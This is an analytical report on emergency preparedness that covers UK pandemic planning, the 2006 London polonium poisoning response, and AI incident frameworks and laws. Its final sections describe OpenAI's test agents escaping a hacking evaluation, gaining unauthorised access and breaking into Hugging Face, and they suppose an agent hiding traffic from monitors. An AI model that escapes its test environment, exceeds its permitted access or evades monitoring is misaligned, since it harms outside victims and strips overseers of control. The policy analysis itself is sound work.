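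The law was less of an obstacle to the lockdown. Ministers in England used powers under a 1984 public health act, which they could have used earlier. The 2011 strategy had discouraged compulsion but had not made it illegal. British contact tracers lacked the access to phone and payment data that South Korean tracers had, but Britain had so few tracers that this probably made little difference in the first weeks.

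The plan partly explains the delay in March. Its presumption against restricting gatherings fits the decision to let about 250,000 people attend the Cheltenham horse races in the second week of that month. But officials following the plan were also meant to take precautions against a severe virus until they knew more, and by February they had reports from China and Italy. Nothing in the plan prevented ministers from changing course, as they did within a few days.

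### Pegasus and planning by route

In July 2024 the UK government announced a review of national resilience in response to Hallett's report. It has since set up a single Cabinet committee, as she recommended. In 2025 it tested its preparations in Exercise Pegasus, which involved thousands of participants from every part of the UK.

The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to the government statement in Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. On three days in September and October 2025, participants worked through the virus's emergence, containment and then mitigation. Unlike Cygnus, the exercise covered the period when tracing and early restrictions might still work. The government planned a further phase on recovery for summer 2026.

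Full results are due in winter 2026. Hallett had recommended a report within three months of an exercise, a deadline the government will miss by a wide margin if the count starts in October 2025. The government used early findings in a new strategy, published in March 2026 alongside its response to the inquiry's second report. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* puts the supporting investment at around £1 billion. National Health Executive lists measures including larger testing and tracing services, stockpiles of laboratory chemicals, and a draft "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" with legal options for different pathogens. Laboratory chemicals are a better precaution than antivirals when the next virus is unknown, because laboratories can use many of them to test for more than one virus.

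DHSC's *UK government approach to implementing the strategy (England only)* explains that the strategy prepares for different scenarios and that the plan for responding to one is separate. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes work on a response plan organised by route of transmission, starting with respiratory and airborne diseases. Under the new approach, the exercise uses an invented disease.

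Planning by route of transmission is a sensible compromise between a separate plan for every virus and a general plan with little detail on any of them. A plan for respiratory diseases can specify masks and ventilation, while a plan for waterborne diseases would need different measures. The enterovirus was a difficult case for this system because some enteroviruses spread both through the air and through contact with faeces.

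Influenza, SARS and COVID-19 are all respiratory, so sorting diseases by route of transmission would not by itself have corrected the mistake in the 2011 plan. The important differences were how long people took to become infectious, whether they spread the virus before feeling ill, how many of them died and whether doctors had a treatment. A new respiratory plan will need instructions that vary with these characteristics, including when to keep tracing contacts after the first unexplained cases appear. It will also need instructions for the first weeks, when officials may not know any of them.

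## The 2006 polonium poisoning in London

The influenza stockpile was only partly useful against a coronavirus. Britain's preparations for radiological terrorism were easier to adapt in November 2006, when the emergency was a murder using polonium.

Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer living in London, drank tea containing the radioactive metal polonium-210 at a Mayfair hotel on 1 November 2006. He died on 23 November. By then, polonium had spread to hotels, restaurants, offices and two hospitals, which thousands of people had worked in or visited.

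The usual scenario for radiological terrorism is a dirty bomb, an explosive that scatters radioactive material. Responders to a bombing know where and when the emergency began. In London, they instead had a dying man whose doctors suspected another poison.

### Three weeks without a diagnosis

The suspected poison was thallium, though it did not explain why Litvinenko's bone marrow had failed. *After Polonium*, in the London Review of Books, recounts how a toxicologist suggested on television on 21 November that the thallium might be radioactive. A detective who saw the interview told the senior investigator, who had samples sent to the Atomic Weapons Establishment. Scientists there found signs of polonium in Litvinenko's urine but thought they were an anomaly. A second sample confirmed the polonium on the day he died.

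Polonium-210 is hard to detect from outside the body because it emits almost nothing but alpha particles, which cannot get through skin. The Health Protection Agency, England's public health body, had a whole-body monitor that detected the rare gamma rays polonium also emits. It could detect as little as about 2 million becquerels (radioactive decays per second). *The polonium-210 poisoning of Mr. Alexander Litvinenko* estimates that Litvinenko swallowed around 4 billion becquerels, of which about a tenth would have reached his blood. The monitor would therefore have detected the polonium, but someone would first have had to suspect radiation.

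Reuters' *Spy case raises questions on U.K. radiation response* quoted security analysts who were alarmed that this took three weeks. The criticism is fair about how long recognition took. The hotel's Pine Bar did not close until the early hours of 24 November, according to CDC's *Information about Public Health Issues Related to Polonium-210 Contamination* (2007). By then cleaners had had three weeks to remove polonium from surfaces, so surveying the rooms could not show how much people had taken in, and the agency had to test the people themselves.

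### Existing skills and a new test

HPA staff describe the testing in *Individual Monitoring Conducted by the Health Protection Agency in the London Polonium-210* (Bailey, Birchall and colleagues, 2010). They credit exercises for nuclear accidents and terrorism with preparing staff for a variety of roles and building working relationships with other laboratories. They had some interest in a favourable account because they took part, but they also list what was missing.

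Much of what they reused came from ordinary work. Public health doctors already knew how to trace and interview people exposed to an infection, and NHS Direct, the national telephone health service, took calls from worried patients. The agency asked anyone who had been to the same places as Litvinenko on 1 November to ring NHS Direct. More than 450 people had called by the time Day (2006) wrote *Former spy's death causes public health alert*, and the service had passed on the details of 18 of them. The service's standard questionnaire meant that the laboratories did not have to test everyone who was anxious.

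*Radiological incident*, by the UK Government Decontamination Service, describes how the service joined the response through existing emergency contact procedures. According to the UK government, Westminster City Council coordinated the clean-up but had to draft a framework for it.

The agency had no routine test for polonium in large numbers of people. The whole-body monitor was no use for this, because a person could take in enough polonium for a very dangerous dose and still show nothing. Polonium leaves the body mainly in faeces, but people are more willing to provide urine, and it is easier to process. Radiation scientists therefore adapted a method they used to measure polonium in food:

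1. The person collected all their urine for 24 hours.
2. Laboratory staff added a known amount of another form of polonium, which would show how much they lost during processing.
3. They broke down the urine with acid and dried it, then dissolved the residue.
4. They put a silver disc in the heated solution for three hours, and polonium settled on it.
5. An alpha detector counted the decays overnight.

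The urine test took two or three days. Everyone's urine contains a little polonium from food and, in smokers, from tobacco. The typical amount is 5 to 15 millibecquerels (thousandths of a becquerel) a day. The scientists decided that a result above 30 millibecquerels a day was probably due to the poisoning. That level is about one radioactive decay every 33 seconds in a full day's urine.

Their laboratory could process about 40 samples a day. When that looked like too few, they sent check samples to other British laboratories to make sure the results agreed. Two of these laboratories measured about 200 samples in December. The staff also needed enough bottles, transport, and instructions that people with little English could follow. They started recording the results in a spreadsheet and built a proper database while they were already processing the first samples.

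### Turning a measurement into advice

The scientists had about 48 hours to decide how to convert a urine test result into a radiation dose. They measured dose in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that accounts for cancer risk. A typical person in Britain receives about 2 mSv a year from natural sources.

For a quick first estimate, they multiplied the urine result by a factor that rose with the time since exposure, because the body gradually loses polonium. For 105 millibecquerels a day, measured 36 days after exposure, the calculation was

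105 × 0.0114 = 1.2 mSv.

Scientists assessed any estimated dose above 1 mSv in detail, and their main difficulty was deciding how the polonium had entered the body. One becquerel a day in urine after 20 days could mean a dose of 26 mSv if the person had breathed in fine particles, but 0.8 mSv if they had swallowed the polonium. The scientists assumed inhalation for a nurse caring for Litvinenko and an equal mixture of inhalation and swallowing for hotel guests, which gave 8 mSv. These assumptions could change the estimated dose far more than any laboratory error.

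| Result | People | What the agency told them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 millibecquerels a day | 613 | No health concern |
| Above 30, dose below 1 mSv | 86 | No health concern |
| 1 mSv to just under 6 mSv | 36 | No health concern |
| 6 mSv or more | 17 | Some concern |

The 6 mSv boundary came from workplace rules, which require medical surveillance for people who might receive that much radiation in a year. Bailey and colleagues admit that they could have justified other boundaries. Radiation specialists assume that every dose adds some risk of cancer, so "no concern" reflected a judgement that the added risk below 6 mSv, under about 0.03%, was too small to be worth discussing. The highest dose, about 100 mSv, added a risk of roughly 0.5% by the same method.

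People in the first three groups received their results by telephone and letter. A senior doctor saw each of the other 17 in person, and the agency offered to check their homes for polonium.

*Assessing public health risk in the London polonium-210 incident, 2006* (2010) describes how officials chose whom to test. They identified 1,029 UK residents connected with the 11 most contaminated places, interviewed 974 and offered tests to 787. They also used early results to decide whom to test next. At one hotel, they started with bar staff and people who had cleaned contaminated rooms, then tested more people after finding polonium in the urine of many of the bar staff. Results for 13 of 16 bar staff were above the reporting level, and nine had doses of at least 1 mSv.

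Among 78 health care workers, 10 had results above the reporting level and only one had a dose of at least 1 mSv. Hospital hygiene, meant mainly to stop infections, probably protected staff from a poison they did not know about. The bar staff may also have been closer to the original polonium.

Many visitors had already gone home. The agency set up a team of up to seven people from its infectious disease centre and local public health staff to reach them through health authorities abroad. It reviewed 664 people from 52 countries and territories, including some who had contacted the agency themselves, and obtained 176 urine results. Thirteen were above the reporting level. British officials could encourage testing in another country but could not arrange it, and some people declined or could not be found.

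Bailey and colleagues wanted two things ready before another incident: a flexible database that people could use from different places, and material explaining what a test result meant for someone's health. Both would be useful after a dirty bomb, a reactor accident or another poisoning. Laboratory capacity would be harder to stretch, since testing 10,000 people at 40 samples a day would take 250 days.

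### Spy story or terrorist attack

Rubin, Page and colleagues (2007), in *Public information needs after the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko with polonium-210*, surveyed 1,000 Londoners by telephone and interviewed 86 people who might have been exposed. In the survey, 11.7% thought their health was at risk, which the researchers found surprisingly low for an incident involving radiation.

People who thought the incident was terrorism had 2.7 times the odds of feeling at risk compared with those who thought it was espionage. People who believed the target was the wider public had 5.9 times the odds compared with those who believed it was one person. These odds ratios are larger than the corresponding ratios of percentages. For example, if 10% of the people who blamed espionage had felt at risk, an odds ratio of 2.7 would mean that about 23% of those who blamed terrorism did, not 27%.

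The espionage explanation may well have reassured people, and some compared the events to a James Bond film. But the survey asked about beliefs and fears at the same time, so anxious people may instead have been quicker to suspect terrorism. Either way, health officials should not claim too much credit for the calm, because the public learned much of the spy story from the news.

According to King's College London's *Litvinenko poisoning caused limited public concern* (2007), 71% of respondents recognised as true the official message that people who had not been in a contaminated area faced no risk. Recognition of the agency's other messages ranged from 15% to 58%. Four in five respondents thought the agency's response had been about right.

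People who might have been exposed were generally satisfied with the information too, but wanted to know more about their own chance of exposure, their urine results and what the incident meant for their health. Dose categories are a quick way to sort hundreds of people, but someone who has just learned that they have polonium in their body may reasonably want a more detailed answer than "no concern".

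American researchers had tried to learn, before any attack, what people would want to know. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention commissioned the Pre-Event Message Development Project from four schools of public health. Over two years, the researchers held 79 focus groups with 884 people and interviewed another 129 individually. They explored reactions to plague, botulism, a nerve agent and a radiological attack, and tested draft messages. Ricardo Wray and his colleagues published the combined findings in 2008. They reported that participants knew little about these threats or how they differed, and wanted concrete, consistent instructions for protecting themselves and their families.

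This fits the London findings, where people also knew little about the material and the most exposed wanted information that applied to them personally. But the American participants were imagining an attack in which they had to act at once. In London, any exposure had happened days or weeks earlier, so a well-tested message telling people to go indoors would have been useless. Londoners needed to know whether they had visited a contaminated bar on a day when they could have been exposed, and how to get tested.

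Message testing is therefore better at showing what kinds of questions people will ask than at supplying the answers. When every scenario is an attack on the public, testing also cannot show how people would react to the same material if they thought the target was one man. Research on what a complete warning contains does not resolve this, since a message can include the hazard, place and action without explaining the motive.

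### Preparedness scores in Israeli hospitals

London is one case, and nobody knows how a less prepared agency would have managed. To look for a more general pattern, *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* (Adini, Goldberg and colleagues, 2012) compared how well 24 Israeli general hospitals had prepared for three kinds of emergency: mass casualties, toxic chemicals and biological events such as pandemics.

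Their checklist had 490 items, chosen with the help of 229 experts. Of these, 239 applied to all three emergencies and the rest to only one. Inspectors reviewed each hospital's written procedures, then visited to check training and drills, staff knowledge, and equipment. For example, they might check whether the emergency department had 15 protective masks within reach. Satisfactory items earned full marks, and weaker ones earned 70%, 30% or nothing. Items the experts thought important carried more weight.

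The researchers then checked whether hospitals that ranked high for one emergency also ranked high for another. The correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, was 0.55 between mass casualties and chemicals, 0.54 between mass casualties and biological events, and 0.46 between chemicals and biological events. These figures are imprecise because there were so few hospitals, and the lowest is compatible with a true value anywhere from near zero to about 0.7.

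Scores for training and drills in any one emergency were related to overall preparedness for all three. Equipment for chemical events was strongly related only to preparedness for chemical events. This makes sense because drills teach staff where to go and who is in charge, while a decontamination shower has a narrower use.

But correlation does not show that preparing for one emergency improved preparedness for another. Adini and colleagues point out that a hospital with strong leadership might prepare well for all of them. The health ministry had also told every hospital to build its plans on the same principles, so a hospital that followed instructions carefully would score well for every type of emergency.

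The checklist itself may have created some of the correlation. The researchers do not say whether the 239 common items counted towards all three totals. If they did, any two totals would share those marks. If every item also had equal weight and a hospital's result on one item was unrelated to its result on any other, the overlap alone would produce correlations of about 0.72 to 0.77, higher than any the researchers found. This is only a rough check because the real items had unequal weights, but it shows that correlations of this size could arise without any transfer.

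The scores also measured preparation rather than how patients fared in an emergency. According to *Measuring healthcare preparedness*, a commentary in the same journal, little evidence links the two, and the researchers had to rely on expert opinion to decide what counted. The study left out radiological events, for which only seven Israeli hospitals had a special role, so it provides no direct evidence about a case like Litvinenko's.

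Later work gives a more specific reason to expect planning for one emergency to help somewhat with another. *Maintaining Preparedness to Severe Though Infrequent Threats* describes how Israeli hospitals base their plans for hazardous materials on the general plan for mass casualties, so staff keep familiar roles. Checklists, information sheets and the poison centre's contact details cover what is specific to hazardous materials. The HPA worked similarly in London, where doctors conducted the kind of interviews they were used to while specialists worked out the dose.

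A trial could test this by choosing hospitals at random for extra mass-casualty drills, then giving every hospital an unannounced chemical exercise. It would need hospitals from more than one small country, because with 12 in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a very large benefit, of about 1.2 standard deviations.

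## Which incidents AI developers and lawmakers planned for

By the summer of 2026, the companies developing the most capable AI models had published plans for severe risks, and lawmakers had begun to specify which accidents the companies must report. These plans and reporting rules focused mostly on criminals who use a model to build weapons, thieves who copy a model, and released models that prove more dangerous than expected. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands on a computer. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

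The main published plans had no specific procedure for a developer whose own agents attack somebody else during a test, though some came close. Less than four months earlier, New York had replaced a law whose wording would probably have covered such an attack.

### Withdrawing a model after release

The idea that developers should prepare in advance to restrict or withdraw a model comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*. Most work on severe risks at the time dealt with testing a model before release. The three researchers, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked what a company should do if the tests missed something. They proposed five kinds of restriction:

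1. Block particular users or groups.
2. Limit how often people can use the model.
3. Filter its outputs or remove some of its capabilities.
4. Forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes ones.
5. Shut the model down, and if necessary destroy it.

One proposed procedure for handling AI incidents is adapted from cybersecurity. A company first identifies threats, sets triggers for a response and decides who has the authority to act. It then monitors the model, applies restrictions when something goes wrong, and afterwards repairs the model and reviews what happened. It should also arrange alternatives for customers who depend on the model, because an emergency service may be using it when the company switches it off.

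One of their invented scenarios resembles the events of July 2026. In it, a company raises its hourly limit on customers' requests, and people start using its model to run agents. Journalists discover that political operatives are using the agents to destabilise a small country. Meanwhile, a worldwide network of agents is searching for trade secrets about American computer chips, partly through cyberattacks, and nobody knows who is directing it. The company's security team restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in critical services, then informs customers, government agencies and industry partners.

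The company in the story already has a plan for users who push a released model into dangerous new uses, which makes responding look easier than it might be. The list of people it contacts also leaves out the chip companies whose secrets the agents were trying to steal.

O'Brien and his colleagues limited their proposals to models that customers use through an interface the developer controls. Most of the restrictions have little purpose when the developer is running the agents itself, because it can stop them. It still has to notice that they are doing something wrong and work out whom they have harmed. The harm in July 2026 happened during a test, whereas the researchers' main worry about tests was that a deceptive model might recognise one and behave well until its release.

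### Frameworks that start with a capability

By the end of 2025, twelve AI developers had published their own plans, called safety frameworks. A typical framework sets if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must protect the model's weights from theft and block dangerous answers before releasing it. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

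So the usual trigger is a test result showing what a model could do, whether or not it has done it. The company can then spend weeks choosing safeguards. But after an incident, it has to stop the damage and contact people within hours, often before anyone understands what happened.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dealt most directly with incidents. Before 2026, it committed the company to writing internal procedures and running exercises for three scenarios: a pause in training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a released model past its safeguards, and the company might respond to a severe one by restricting access.

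These scenarios are sensible, and all three concern Anthropic's own models and customers. None involves an outside organisation that has never used the model but finds one of the model's agents on a server. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, so a pause would now depend partly on whether it had a significant lead over competitors. This made the first scenario less likely.

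OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. A model rated "High" in any of them needed safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" also needed them during development. A model could be good enough at hacking to escape a test without having reached "Critical", the level that required safeguards during development.

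Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability levels. In September 2025 the company extended it to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down, and to large-scale internal use. It also said it aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a level that posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. The framework is closer to the July case than OpenAI's three areas are, because it covers a model working against its operators inside the company. But a notification would still depend on the model having a dangerous capability, and it would go to a government.

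*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means companies could have made up much of the shortfall without inventing new methods.

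| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance, which includes decision-making. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development but didn't make clear who had the final say. Most also scored close to zero on looking for risks they did not already know about, because they concentrated on familiar categories such as weapons and hacking. For loss of control, they tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of measures they had ready. A company with these gaps could be poorly prepared for a model that does something nobody asked for, even if it had prepared well for one that helps terrorists.

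The percentages depend partly on judgement. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was. They work at SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management, and one of them had led the work that supplied their benchmark. Another group using different weights could easily have put the median at 25%. The near-zero scores for unknown risks would be harder to dismiss, because almost any written procedure would have earned something.

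In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a promise to respond "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to phone the victim within 24 hours.

### What the laws count as an incident

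The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, introduced the term "critical safety incident". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

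The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The second is death or bodily injury caused by someone stealing, changing or gaining access to a model's weights. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth, which doesn't require any injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

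Lawmakers had clearly considered models acting by themselves. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must also describe how they manage the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must normally send summaries of any assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. The form for reporting an incident must record whether it was associated with internal use. The law mostly lacks a category for an internal incident that does limited damage to someone else.

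New York first chose a broader definition of a reportable incident. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version of the RAISE Act that state lawmakers passed in 2025. A developer would have had to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, unauthorised use of a model, or the theft or escape of its weights. The requirement applied if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

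Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its text with California's. She and Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, agreed to use much of the California text but keep some of New York's provisions (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The amended version contains the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's SB 53 (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). It became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*) and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

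The original act would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it. Hochul signed it in December 2025, so without the amendments New York's broader rule would have been in force by the end of March, before the intrusion in July.

In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, supporters presented the final law as stronger than California's, partly because developers must report within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline does make the law stronger, but it doesn't apply to events outside the law's definition, and New York had moved to California's position on that definition.

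The European Union covers more types of incident. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm and includes a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which count even if they injure no one and cause less than a billion dollars in damage.

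| Rules | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The developer determines that one has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

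Both states also require a developer to inform a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

When the reporting period starts matters almost as much as how long it lasts. Suppose engineers find good evidence of a reportable incident on 1 March 2027, when all three sets of rules should apply, but do not confirm it until 8 March. New York's deadline would be 4 March, so the developer might have to report four days before it was sure what had happened. The EU's deadline for a cybersecurity breach would be 6 March. California's would be 16 March if the evidence counts as discovery, or 23 March if discovery means confirmation.

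### Playbooks for attacks on AI

In January 2025, after two exercises with companies and other agencies, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. It includes a checklist of what companies can tell CISA about an incident or a software weakness. Taking part is voluntary, and because the playbook mainly covers information sharing, it leaves most of the response to the company.

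The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) covers the response in more detail. The coalition is an industry group whose founding members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its framework lists 20 types of incident in five groups, and one of them is "Rogue Agentic AI", an agent that takes unexpected actions. The framework's example is an agent that closes a curtain when someone says "thanks". An agent that breaks into a company's systems would fit the same description, so responders would have little idea what to do from the label alone.

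The coalition says each playbook should cover how to detect one type of incident, judge its severity, contain it and recover from it. Each should also include pre-approved messages for people inside and outside the organisation. The framework's six sample playbooks deal with poisoned training data, malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads, two ways of corrupting an agent's memory, a poisoned document collection, and the theft of cloud credentials. All six are for attacks on an AI system or the computers around it, and none is for an AI system attacking someone else.

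Much of the general guidance would still have been useful because it applies whatever the agent was doing. To contain an incident involving an agent, the coalition recommends disabling its tools and reducing its permissions. It also recommends that staff log every tool the agent uses and copy the evidence before shutting anything down. The log could show which outside systems the agent had reached. A sample table lists who takes a model offline and who speaks to outsiders.

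The early steps of the investigation fit an escaped agent less well. Responders confirm that they have a security incident, classify it by type of attack and try to identify the attacker. A team that followed these steps after its own agent had broken into another company might spend the first few hours looking for an intruder in its own systems. The framework also divides responsibility between the providers of AI systems and the organisations that use them, and the victim of an escaped agent may be neither.

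Two months before the July intrusion, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety association, described how incident information should move between companies and governments. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes voluntary sharing among companies and others, formal reports to an authority, and the work of containing an incident. The forum warned that a duty to report does not guarantee the capacity to respond. It recommended that companies write playbooks, test how staff escalate a problem, and get to know outside partners before an incident, but its brief does not include a playbook.

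In March 2025 the forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. By May 2026 six companies were taking part: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An agent's escape from a test would probably count as evidence of a dangerous capability, because the agreement mentions offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. A developer in the group could then have told the other five companies, which did not include Hugging Face.

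The forum wanted precise, fairly narrow definitions of reportable incidents, and thought near-misses should be shared voluntarily. It argued that otherwise regulators would receive so many reports that they might overlook the serious ones, and companies might share less with each other for fear of triggering a legal duty. It also thought short deadlines could make reports unreliable if companies were expected to have found the cause by then. Its members would have to file these reports, so they benefit from narrow definitions and longer deadlines.

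The worry about the volume of reports is reasonable, but the worry about deadlines seems weaker for the two state laws. They require only the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and developers can amend the report later. Near-misses can also be more valuable than the forum's division suggests. When a valve stuck at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977, nobody was injured, but the operators who most needed to hear about it worked for a different company.

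### An agent that escapes from a test

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking ability. One of the agents escapes the test environment, enters another company's servers, and copies some passwords. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to a few million dollars. The table applies each text to this case.

| Text | Deciding words or condition | Would it cover the case? |
|---|---|---|
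| *Deployment corrections* (2023) | Dangers that "develop or are detected after deployment" | No, because the developer has not released the model |
| Anthropic's three scenarios | A pause at a threshold, an incident involving weights, or a severe jailbreak | No, unless the agent also took weights |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | A model reaches a capability level | Doubtful: the escape might show that it has, but the event itself is not the trigger |
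| SB 53, loss of control | "causing death or bodily injury" | No |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Almost certainly not, because the damage is too small |
| SB 53, deception | "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | Doubtful |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025, described by Hunton | "other than at the request of a user" | Probably, but New York replaced it |
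| RAISE Act as amended in S. 8828 | The same four kinds of incident as SB 53 | Doubtful, and not in force until 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful, but more likely than under SB 53 |
| CISA playbook | Voluntary sharing about AI security incidents | The developer could use it, but would not have to |
| Coalition for Secure AI framework | "Agentic AI taking unexpected actions" | Yes as a type of incident, but without a sample playbook |
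| Frontier Model Forum brief | Voluntary sharing of precursor events and dangerous capabilities | Probably, but only as voluntary sharing |

It is unclear whether a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code covers only attacks on the model or also attacks by it. It is also unclear how far the code's duties apply before a company puts the model on the European market. A developer that plans to sell the model there would have a weaker argument for not reporting an incident than one building it only for its own research.

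Whether SB 53 applies depends partly on how the agent escaped. If it used an unpatched flaw in the network and made no attempt to hide, it got around the developer's controls, but perhaps without the "deceptive techniques" that the law requires. Disguising its traffic so that the monitoring software would ignore it looks much more like deception. The developer could then point to the exception for evaluations, but that covers only a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. A hacking test has a different purpose, so the exception probably would not apply. A regulator would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

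The result changes if the developer was testing whether the agent would hide from its monitoring. The exception would then fit well, even though the agent had entered a real company's servers. Under this wording, the exception depends on why the developer ran the test, regardless of the damage outside the laboratory.

Some exception is justified because developers deliberately provoke deception in tests to find it before release, and they might run fewer tests if they had to report every time they succeeded. The lawmakers could still have protected this testing by limiting the exception to behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment. An engineer could usually check that from network logs, without anyone having to argue about the test's purpose.

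Even a report that met every requirement might not reach the company whose passwords the agent had copied. Under both state laws, developers report to a state office or, in an emergency, to the police or another public authority. Neither law requires them to contact the owner of the systems, and both exempt the reports from public records requests. General data breach laws may also apply, but they usually require the organisation that held the data to notify those affected, and it would have to discover the break-in before it could warn its customers.

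A pre-agreed message for this case would be short. The owner needs to know which systems the agent reached and when, which passwords or keys it used, whether it has stopped, and whom to call. Nearly all of this is the same for a hospital, a bank or a software company, so a developer could write one template in an afternoon. The developer would also need a way to find the right person at an organisation it has no relationship with.

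Companies may have had better plans than the ones they published. They have good reasons to keep internal playbooks private, since these often contain phone numbers, passwords and details of security systems. Outsiders cannot assess the private plans, and the low scores for published frameworks do not show that those plans were equally thin. OpenAI's response in July is some evidence of how well it had prepared.

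## OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion

On 17 July 2026 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to find out whether a break-in there had affected any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the break-in, but the company says its staff found no evidence of this until 20 July.

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym when they escaped their test environment and entered outside systems, mainly Hugging Face's. OpenAI's staff did much of the routine intrusion response well, such as saving evidence and cancelling passwords. They had more trouble recognising what kind of incident they faced, both on 17 July and in the weeks before the break-in.

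### From the first signs to the full report

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decide that it need not stop |
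| 5 July | Staff discover unauthorised administrator access to a software service the agents use, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their own research systems, and they begin stopping the tests |
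| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI corrects and expands its statement |
| 5 August | OpenAI's researchers describe earlier break-ins to its own systems at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

News reports differ on how long OpenAI took to tell Hugging Face about the intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the delay as a week. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, gives it as about ten days. The figures differ mainly because the first is counted from the end of the intrusion and the second from the beginning.

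### What OpenAI asked on 17 July

OpenAI asked the normal question for a company whose supplier has had a break-in. Such a company needs to know which of its data the supplier held and whether to change its passwords. It has to ask something else only if it might have caused the break-in itself.

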